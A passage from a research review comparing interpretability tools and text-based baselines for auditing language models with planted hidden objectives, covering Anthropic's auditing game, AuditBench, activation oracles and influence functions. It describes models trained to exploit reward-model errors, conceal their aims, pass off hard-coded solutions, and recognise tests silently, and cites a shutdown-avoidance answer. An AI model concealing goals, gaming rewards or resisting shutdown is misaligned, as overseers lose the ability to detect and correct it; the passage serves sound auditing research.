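Activation oracles have had more training, but Jakkli and colleagues found that they also revealed little beyond the text on Qwen3 32B. In one experiment, the model worked on a puzzle with or without a key piece of information. The researchers forced it to write the same words at one point in both versions and gave the oracle the activations for those words. When asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported that information was missing for 59% of the complete puzzles.

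They also tested the oracle at 2,300 points where the model was about to change its line of reasoning for a reason that wasn't obvious from the text. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. When they edited the earlier reasoning to change the reason, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and each time it repeated a word from just before the activation.

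Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of these tests had underestimated the tool. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a task of detecting sycophancy, where the model shifts its answer toward the user's opinion, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But when judged by the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No", it ranks a sycophantic answer above an honest one 83% of the time. Jakkli and colleagues had also reported a ranking score, between 55% and 60%, on their own sycophancy test. The habit of answering "No" therefore explains the gap only if they computed that score from the final answers instead of the probabilities.

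The number of activations also matters. Asked why Qwen3 8B was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3 8B's own score with the full text, so the oracle partly meets the test. However, only the oracle had special training for this. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only control on the oracle's tasks and it performed similarly, but they don't regard that single run as strong evidence. When they trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

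NLAs raise the same doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests. They use these tests only to compare NLAs with one another. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore looked for facts that a model represents but can't report. They asked Qwen3 8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. They asked in 32 ways, and for almost all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text.

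Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better still from the text alone, so the text contained the information and Qwen couldn't state it. An auditor of a small model might therefore do better to give the transcripts to a larger one. An auditor of the most capable model available has no stronger one to use, so the NLA could be worthwhile there.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested the NLA on a question that the text doesn't settle. The model saw 30 questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. The task was to determine, when the model answered wrongly, whether it would have answered differently without the mark. Neither a better design, which improved most of the NLA's other scores, nor training beyond the first 100 steps raised its score on this task. They cite another study in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, did no better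 than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behavior.

### The same text in different models

The clearest positive results come from models that other researchers fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which three such models, each with a different secret word, received the same prompt. A verbalizer trained only on the original model produced a different explanation for each. Text inversion can't account for the differences, because the text was the same. The verbalizer also couldn't have learned the secret words in its training.

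Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models that had one. The method beat a black-box baseline at detecting emergent misalignment, but it did not beat the best existing methods for comparing two models.

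These results pass the test, but the cases were fairly easy. Training a model to hint at one word in every conversation probably shifts its activations toward that word almost everywhere. Jakkli and colleagues got a similar result by adding a small "pirate" vector to a model's activations. The oracle detected the change before it was visible in the written output, while a language model reading that output found nothing unusual. A hidden aim that affects behavior only in rare situations would leave a much weaker trace in the activations.

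Anthropic's case studies are closer to real use. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other languages. In one, they mentioned Russian before the prompt's only obvious clue, the word "vodka", when a reader would have had little reason to expect Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original language. The case studies are strong evidence that the explanations add information beyond the text, but they cover only five transcripts, which the researchers picked because the fault had occurred. The researchers also did not ask someone who had only the text to guess the language.

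In another case, after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA explanation mentioned "rabbit", the word the model would use to end its next line. Many readers would guess the same rhyme from the text alone, but the researchers also found good evidence that the explanation described something the model used. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" in roughly half or more of the samples, depending on the strength of the change.

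The best-known finding is that Claude may represent a situation as a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this in NLA explanations for 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. But benchmark problems also look different from ordinary conversations, and the researchers' text-based comparison counted only cases where Claude explicitly wrote that it might be in a test. A stronger baseline would have another model rate how much each transcript looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that steering Claude's activations toward or away from the idea of being tested moved the NLA's measurements accordingly. This shows that the measurements respond to the activations, but not how often someone reading only the text would reach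 the same conclusion.

In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data found its hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The motive wasn't written in the conversations. But the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer may have used what it had learned from the planted documents as well as the activations. This matters little to an auditor, but it makes the audit a less clean test than the one with secret words.

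### Searching a library of activations

A tool can pass the test and still not be worth training if a simpler method extracts the same information. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, replaced the trained explainer with a search. They ran about 3,900 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, through Gemma 2 9B. They stored each token's activation from one layer along with the surrounding text, which gave an index of 26 million entries. They estimate that the SAEs they compared against were trained on about a billion activations.

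Their system, HARP, gives this index to an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive language model. The agent never sees the text behind the activation a that it has to explain. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Find the stored activations most similar to a, and read the passages they came from.
2. Look for a common theme, such as music, and average the matching activations to get a direction u of length one.
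3. Remove that direction: a′ = a − (a · u) u.
4. Search again with a′ to find the next theme.

This is RepSim with a language model to read the results.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Same, against related texts without the concept | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering | 0.20 | – | 0.02 |
| Naming a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
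| Finding the user's gender as the model assumes it | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also found more of the main themes in legislative summaries and Wikipedia passages than either trained tool. It did badly on the legislative summaries at first because the index contained few legal texts, so the researchers added some, which took no retraining.

Retrieval does not explain all of these wins. To detect a concept, the agent wrote 25 example sentences with and without it and took the difference between their average activations. It used the same procedure to find the user's gender. Those results therefore repeat the earlier finding that difference-in-means beats SAE features. The comparison also lacks a text-only control, which would probably have done well at finding a passage's themes and detecting concepts. In AxBench, bag of words scored 0.914 at concept detection, though on a much larger set of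 concepts.

The secret words are the most informative part of the comparison because the prompts were generic requests for a hint and contained nothing about the word. HARP searched once for each activation and took the word from the passages it found. The oracle's seven-point lead is the best sign here that its training added something, but with only 20 secret words, a different selection could easily narrow or widen that lead.

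## Auditing models with hidden behaviors: searching the data, talking to the model, reading its activations

In the tests so far, each tool had something specific to explain, such as an answer, a feature or an activation. An alignment audit usually begins with only a model that may have a hidden aim, and perhaps its training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up such an audit as a game at Anthropic. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden aim, and four teams who didn't know the aim tried to find it.

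### Four teams and one hidden objective

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-written articles, paper abstracts and memos that described these errors as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the other five more often than before, although the researchers had not deliberately rewarded that. It had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

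Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. The largest sample held 4.5 million passages, and about 1 in 10,000 was a planted document about reward-model errors. To win, a team had to explain why the model often ended poems with a verse about the poem itself and list more than 90% of the errors. The table shows how long teams took to discover that the model knew about the invented errors.

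| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Prompting, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prompting, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No discovery | 14+ | 70+ |

The first three teams all won by finding the planted documents, and could then list the errors easily. Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors.

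Access to the training data probably explains why the teams' results differed. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so in practice it had what Team 4 had plus the data. The teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

The evidence that SAEs made the audit faster is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers had planned only one team with SAEs. One member, working in New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others in California had woken up. The researchers then counted this auditor as Team 1 and everyone who hadn't seen the solution as Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group, and Team 2 took longer than the team without SAEs.

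### Could a text search have found the documents?

Team 1's auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active. One of these features was most active on training passages that turned out to be planted documents. At first this looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was trained to conceal.

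Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query for an embedding baseline, which doesn't use the audited model. A planted document ranked 20th in the results. The auditor had examined almost 200 features to find the right one, though looking at a different token of the sentence would have shortened the list considerably.

They also tried a plain keyword search, which returns every document containing the given words. The table compares it with the embedding search. The embedding queries for specific behaviors were short descriptions, such as "Recommending popular movies".

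| Subject of the search | Keyword search: planted documents among the results | Embedding search: rank of the first planted document |
|---|---|---|
| "AI model" | 1 in 2 | 6 |
| "reward hack" | 1 in 7 | – |
| "concerning behavior" | 1 in 27 | – |
| Adding decimal places to numbers | 1 in 47 | 1 |
| Giving the atomic numbers of elements | fewer than 1 in 400 | 1 |
| Recommending movies | fewer than 1 in 400 | 32 |
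| Ending poems with a verse about the poem | fewer than 1 in 400 | failed |

Word matching worked well for general terms about AI but mostly failed for the odd behaviors themselves. Words like "movie" and "recommend" are too common to single out a few hundred documents among millions. The keyword search didn't rank its results. BM25 does, so it might have done better, but the researchers didn't test it.

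The SAE had an advantage when the query was an example of the behavior instead of a description, so it evidently did more than match similar texts. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of an omelette recipe with chocolate. A text search for that recipe returns other recipes, which don't explain the behavior. But when the model processes the recipe, a feature about reward-model errors is the 18th most active of a million. Across six such examples, the best reward-model feature ranked between 18th and 62nd. One of the six was a poem with an extra verse, the behavior for which both kinds of search had failed.

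In practice, an auditor who finds chocolate in an omelette recipe can search for a short description of the problem instead of the whole recipe, and such descriptions often worked. The ranks of 18 to 62 also come from an SAE that the researchers trained after the game, because the SAEs the teams used had less clear features for reward-model errors.

SAEs also allow a test that no text search can provide. To see whether a feature f helps produce a completion C after a prompt P, the researchers turned the feature up and down and measured

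effect = log p(C | P, with f × (1 + α)) − log p(C | P, with f × (1 − α))

With α = 4, a reward-model feature had the fifth-largest effect, ignoring sign, on adding chocolate to the omelette. This connects the planted documents to the behavior, whereas a search only shows that the two are about similar things. However, the researchers had seen results before they chose α and decided to ignore the sign. Some reward-model features also appeared to suppress the behavior they should have promoted, and nobody could explain why.

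The follow-up covered eight techniques, including ways of prompting the model. When the researchers supplied the opening words of its answer, the model mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them 11% of the time. When they had it continue a text about the assistant, instead of answering as the assistant, it revealed the reward-model errors in 11.4% of samples. Adding random noise to its activations revealed them less than 1% of the time. The researchers rated both text search and SAE features as effective if the auditor has some idea of what to look for. But they already knew the hidden behavior when they chose their queries, and they concluded that only more blind tests could show whether interpretability tools help in practice.

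### Documents that name the behavior

Search worked largely because the planted documents described the behavior in plain words. A real model may develop an aim from many small influences in training, even if no document states it. Marks and colleagues accept this and think keyword searches are unlikely to be useful on real pretraining data.

Other traces of the set-up made the planted documents easier to find. The documents were next to each other in the sample, so a team that found one would find several. The model that wrote them also reused a few invented names. Team 3 found its first planted document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name it had noticed in a training conversation. It was about to search for "reward model", which would also have worked.

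The explicit documents probably helped the other techniques too. They may have made it easier for an SAE to form a feature about reward-model errors, and they gave the model sentences to repeat. Even with an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed something about the errors. In a comment on Anthropic's summary, one of the researchers wrote that the explicit documents were plausibly important for every technique in the study. A more realistic model might therefore have been harder for all the teams to audit, though it's not clear which technique would have been affected most.

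The documents that the text search found described the behavior and also helped cause it, whereas many of the supporting sentences in the fact-tracing tests were not influential. When the researchers repeated the training without these documents, the model's rate of exploiting the five held-out errors rose only from 17% to 20%. With the documents included, they reported an increase of 28%.

### AuditBench: an agent with one extra tool

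Four human teams are too few for a reliable comparison, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and had it audit 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, some always flatter the user, some favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some pass off hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as real solutions.

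The researchers made four models for each behavior by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess it, meaning not to state it openly. They planted the behavior with either chat transcripts that show it or 40,000 documents that describe it. In both ways of preventing confession, they trained the model on answers from which another model had removed the confession. In the stricter one, they also trained it to avoid the original answers.

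The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model for each tool, or 896 in all.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, in batches | 58.0% |
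| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of an answer, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent saw all the answers. The same techniques did no better than plain chat when the agent had to write each prompt itself, so the improvement came from the automation.

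The three best tools are black-box, but they aren't lexical, since they depend entirely on what the audited model writes. None of the tools searches the training data, so AuditBench doesn't include the method that worked for Team 3. A search might do very well on half of the models. Their planted documents describe tests of a fictional model called PRISM-4, which is also the audited models' name. If the documents were mixed into ordinary web text, BM25 should find such a rare name easily. The transcripts used to train the other half would be harder to find, because they show a behavior without describing it.

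The best tool, text continuation, may partly make up for the missing search. It has the model extend ordinary text outside the chat format, and models trained on documents tend to produce text like those documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with the stricter training. Its overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. On models trained with transcripts and the stricter training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

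White-box tools also did best on document-trained models. With the weaker training against confession, the five tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On the matching transcript-trained models, they were within a point of plain chat. With the stricter training, they fell 3.5 points below plain chat on document-trained models and 3.8 points below on transcript-trained ones. The four groups are equal in size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out overall. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss, and the other four tools alone would average about three points above plain chat.

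Activation oracles, which answer questions in words about a model's activations, were among the best of the five. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. They helped in one case, where models that had been trained on documents criticized proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 audits with plain chat, 8 with the SAE, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two of the batch prompting tools.

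The comparison may underrate SAEs. The agent could give the batch tools a hint and call them again, but the SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 general prompts. Goodfire had also trained the SAE for the original Llama, before anyone planted a behavior. In Anthropic's game, by contrast, the SAEs' training data included the planted documents.

### Why useful evidence often didn't help the agent

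Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model read a fixed set of the tool's outputs and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. In the other, a model that knew the behavior judged whether individual outputs gave strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

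The agent often did not use a tool it had. In two thirds of the audits where it had the one-at-a-time version of text continuation, the agent never tried that tool. This largely explains why the batch version, which uses the same technique, did so much better.

Some tools distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent about a third as many test prompts as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those prompts to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the agent found models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but it found models with strong views on animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

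Even good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right guess. For the model that hard-codes programming answers, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check whether the model's solutions worked. The connection is much easier to see when you already know the answer, as the model judging the evidence did.

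A low score in AuditBench can therefore mean either that a tool gives little information or that Haiku 4.5 couldn't use it. A stronger agent, or a person with experience of SAEs, might learn more from the same features. But for someone choosing a tool today, the result with the agent matters more than the standalone score, because evidence improves an audit only if the auditor acts on it.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, examined more closely whether white-box tools add information. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output for the same ten cases, and had to predict its other decisions.

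They also trained some models to give the true reason after each decision and others to give a false one, and gave the rest no training in giving reasons. When the reasons were true, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, methods that use gradients to measure how much each fact affected the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs gave no reliable benefit. According to their analysis, the gradients mostly reflected which facts the decision depended on, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were present and their values.

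The researchers also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help an ideal predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( I / 2 )

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about a new decision, beyond what the ten known decisions, the model's explanation and the new case already provide. If the explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help an ideal predictor. A real agent is not ideal, so a tool could still help it by presenting known information more clearly. AuditBench's batch tools may work partly this way, since the agent could in principle have written all of their prompts itself.

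### Activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

In one important test, an agent that could read activations did far better than agents that could only chat. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts about subjects like cake baking, some gave risky financial advice, and some gave hints about a secret word. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original:

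1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over all the texts. This gives one difference vector δ for each of the five positions.
3. List the words that the model associates with δ.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read what it writes.

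For a model with false baking facts, the words in step 3 included "culinary", even though the ordinary texts had nothing to do with baking. When the researchers added δ and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to work out what each model had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject.

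| What the agent had | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Chat alone was not enough, even though each prompt went to both the original and the fine-tuned model. But the winning method is also simple. It averages and subtracts activations, much like the difference-in-means method that beat SAE features in AxBench, and it needs neither gradients nor a newly trained tool. Its main requirement is the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

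The way researchers made these models probably explains much of the success. Every fine-tuning example for the baking model is about baking, so the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations toward baking all the time, even on the first words of an unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the shift. With u as the difference vector scaled to length one, they replaced each fine-tuned activation h by

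h − ( (h − h_original) · u ) u

This gives h the same component along u as the original model's activation and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose for all three models they tested, so the shift had been useful there. On ordinary text, the loss fell for two of the three, as expected if the shift was a kind of overfitting. The third model's loss rose slightly, but replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect.

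Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was never above 2. However, mixing in ordinary text also made one of the models learn the false facts less well. Broad training on many kinds of conversation, which is how developers turn a base model into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace. A hidden aim acquired during such training might be much harder to find with this method.

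### The training recipe can change the result of an audit

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that mixing in ordinary text doesn't reliably remove the traces, so it isn't an easy way to make realistic test models. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted most of the models so that those with the same habit showed it about equally often. This was to prevent a tool from succeeding on one model simply because its habit was stronger.

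The results still varied widely with the training method. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made activation oracles less accurate in two comparisons and more accurate in two others, and had little effect in the other four. A method that made a habit hard to find in one model didn't always do so in another. Changing the order of the training data usually made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the pattern.

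The habits were generally harder to find in two set-ups that were more realistic. In the first, the researchers changed some of OLMo 2's preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) and repeated the training stage that used it. For activation oracles and steering, these models were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to interpret. In the second, the researchers trained a fresh model on answers written by a model that already had the habit. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones, possibly because the answers contained the habit in ordinary prose, without the odd style of the original training data.

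Training can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) checked whether test models could still chat, recall facts and reason as well as the models they came from. In a sample of 80 Pando models that had not been trained to give reasons, chat quality was 85.7% of the original's. Some of these models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reason when asked for one, which makes prompting look worse than it would on an undamaged model. Retraining all 80 on preference data restored much of the lost ability.

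Damage to a model can also make white-box tools look less useful than they are. The logit lens, for example, treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would then predict. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, it revealed more about the hidden habit in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

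Wang and colleagues then made 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a bias in answering medical questions. Some chose lower doses for Asian patients, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. An agent chatted with each version to audit it, with or without a white-box tool, and another model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5.

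The agent's success varied greatly with the type of bias. It was best at finding the race bias and worst at finding the age bias. All three white-box tools (honesty steering, SAE features and a variant of the logit lens) helped with race, but steering lowered the average grade for age by 0.21. Prompting worked better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). This fits the Pando result that asking works well when the model's explanation contains the real reason, although here nobody had trained the models to explain their choices truthfully or falsely.

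Less damaged models were sometimes easier to audit and sometimes harder. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about it in both their reasoning and the white-box readout. Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality revealed less about it in the readout. These are only correlations, and the training method may have changed something else that affected both a model's quality and how much it revealed.

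The researchers recommend training on preference data and then moving the model's weights part of the way back toward the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one example with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 kept the bias about as strong and brought the model closer to the original on their other measures. They advise against routinely mixing in chat data, the remedy Minder and colleagues suggested. Mixing it in made the models' reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons, and there were hardly any readable traces to remove from these medical models' activations.

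Even a carefully made test model has a behavior that someone chose and planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much interpretability tools help an agent predict a model's behavior, points out that a benefit on planted behaviors may not carry over to natural ones. The natural cases described earlier, such as Claude answering English prompts in Russian, avoid this problem, but researchers had noticed those behaviors before they used a tool to explain them. An auditor searching an ordinary model for an unknown behavior has no known behavior to check the results against, so if the search finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the tool missed something.

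## Why the cheap methods keep up, and what the benchmarks reward

Text search found the planted documents in Anthropic's auditing game, and BM25 beat gradient methods at tracing facts, but these successes may have different causes. The benchmark may reveal the answer, the more compute-intensive method may have a fixable flaw, or the model's behavior may really depend on particular words. The mathematics of gradient methods also makes them agree with word matching to some extent.

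### Word matching inside a gradient

A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a matrix of weights. Each token also has an error vector δ, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is the error vector times the input vector, so the dot product of two gradients splits into two factors:

(δ₁ a₁ᵀ) · (δ₂ a₂ᵀ) = (δ₁ · δ₂) × (a₁ · a₂)

A pair of tokens therefore scores highly only if both the errors and the inputs are similar. To compare two texts, add up this product over every pair of tokens, one from each text. (RepSim roughly keeps the input similarity and drops the errors.)

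The embedding layer is a linear layer whose input is 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, so the input similarity is 1 if two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that gradient similarity at this layer is therefore a sum over only the tokens that both texts contain.

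Take the query "Curie left Warsaw" and the training sentence "Chopin left Warsaw", with made-up error vectors of two numbers each:

| Query token and error | Training token and error | Error similarity | Input similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (2, 1) | Chopin (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| left (1, 0) | left (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warsaw (1, 2) | Warsaw (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The other six pairs, such as "Curie" with "left", also give 0, so the total is 5. A word matcher that gave "left" a weight of 1 and "Warsaw" a weight of 4 would get the same score. Pairing "Curie" with "Chopin" adds nothing, even though their errors are identical.

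Unlike BM25's weights, these weights depend on context, because the errors pass back through the whole model. Yeh and colleagues measured this for the word "not" in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The word contributed 0.34 to the similarity between an example with "I do not like him" and one with "I do not like to read". It contributed −0.05 when the other example contained "She not only started playing the piano", where "not" doesn't negate anything.

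In deeper layers, the inputs are activations, and different words can have similar ones. If the activations for "Curie" and "Chopin" had a dot product of 0.6, that pair would contribute 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the gradient could reflect a link between two Polish emigrants that word matching would not detect.

Words also matter at the output layer, but there they are the words the model has to predict. The error vector is the model's probability for each possible next token, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that actually comes next. Suppose "Warsaw" comes next in both texts, and each time the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest over many other tokens. The error similarity is then about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the next tokens differ and the model gave both a low probability, the similarity is close to zero. This may be why TracIn tended to retrieve FTRACE sentences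 with the same answer in the blank, regardless of their other content.

### How the Hessian can act like IDF

The curvature correction can make gradients behave even more like a search formula. K-FAC, the simpler version of EK-FAC, turns the product into

(δ₁ᵀ S⁻¹ δ₂) × (a₁ᵀ A⁻¹ a₂)

where S and A are averages of δδᵀ and aaᵀ over the training data. At the embedding layer, A is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the frequencies of the tokens, so dividing by A weights each shared word by one over its frequency. That is a much harsher version of IDF. In the earlier example of a million sentences, "in" occurred in 4,000 times as many sentences as "Warsaw". Its weight here would be roughly 4,000 times smaller, whereas BM25's IDF weights differ only about tenfold. (The small constant that researchers add to the Hessian softens this.)

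The correction matches IDF exactly only in the embedding layer, which researchers often leave out of EK-FAC. But in other layers, it still gives less weight to input directions that many texts share. This fits Anders and colleagues' finding that the correction brought gradient rankings closer to BM25's.

### What larger models add

Grosse and colleagues provide the best check on this account because they compared which texts most influenced models of different sizes. One query was an answer in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of tokens with the answer, but few had anything to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with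 the crew to stay. For a math problem about selling clips, the influential texts included a lawsuit over elevator clips for the small model and worked calculations for the large one.

They also restricted the calculation to one third of the large model's layers at a time. With only the lower or upper third, the top texts shared words with the model's answer. With only the middle third, they were related to it mainly by theme. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the lower and upper layers led to passages containing the name of the index, while the middle layers led to a passage about other economic indicators. We would expect this pattern from the derivation, although they left out the embedding and output layers, where word matching should be strongest.

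These are mostly selected examples, and they don't mean that every small-model result is only word matching. For simple facts, even the small model's top texts often contained the information needed. But most comparisons with BM25 used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they may make influence look more lexical than it is in the largest models.

Even when influence tracks shared words, it also depends on their order. Grosse and colleagues tested this with a made-up fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training sentences that gave the office first and the name second had a strong influence on a query in that order. Sentences with the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them didn't change it. BM25 would give both orders the same score. Both orders state the fact, so in a test of finding supporting documents, this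 sensitivity to order lowers a gradient method's score even if it correctly reflects how the model learns.

### Removing the matched texts

Yeh and colleagues also tested how much of their method's success came from word matching. They fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on three classification tasks, removed the training examples that each method ranked highest for a test example, and retrained. One method replaced the model's input similarity with TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25, but kept the similarity of the output errors. The table shows the average fall in the model's score for the correct class. A larger fall indicates a better method.

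| Method | Toxic comments | News topics | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, last layer | 0.013 | 0.021 | −0.006 |
| TF-IDF with output errors | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.004 |
| Gradients, embedding layer | 0.099 | 0.174 | 0.198 |

Word matching worked far better than last-layer gradients for toxic comments and news, where single words reveal a lot about the class. It had almost no effect on sentence inference, where one "not" can reverse the answer. Embedding-layer gradients also rely on shared words, but they did well on all three tasks because they weight those words by context.

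In a further test, the methods could choose only from the tenth of the toxic-comment data that shared the fewest words with the query. The embedding-layer method still beat the last-layer one, 0.018 to 0.006, by using tokens that nearly every text contains, including the markers for its start and end. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers excluded those tokens. The effects were small and appeared only when the researchers kept the word vectors fixed during training. With ordinary training, removing low-overlap examples made no difference, whichever method chose them.

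### Five explanations for a tie

The following explanations can be true together, but each predicts a different result in at least one experiment.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The labels follow shared words | Paraphrase the evidence, including its rare words, and add distractors | The cheap method loses its lead |
| The test asks for supporting documents, but the tool estimates influence | Remove each method's choices and retrain | The expensive method has the larger effect |
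| The expensive estimate is too noisy | Repair the estimate without changing the data | Its score rises sharply |
| A planted behavior left its vocabulary in the data | Plant the same behavior without naming it, and repeat a text-only search | The search fails although the model still has the behavior |
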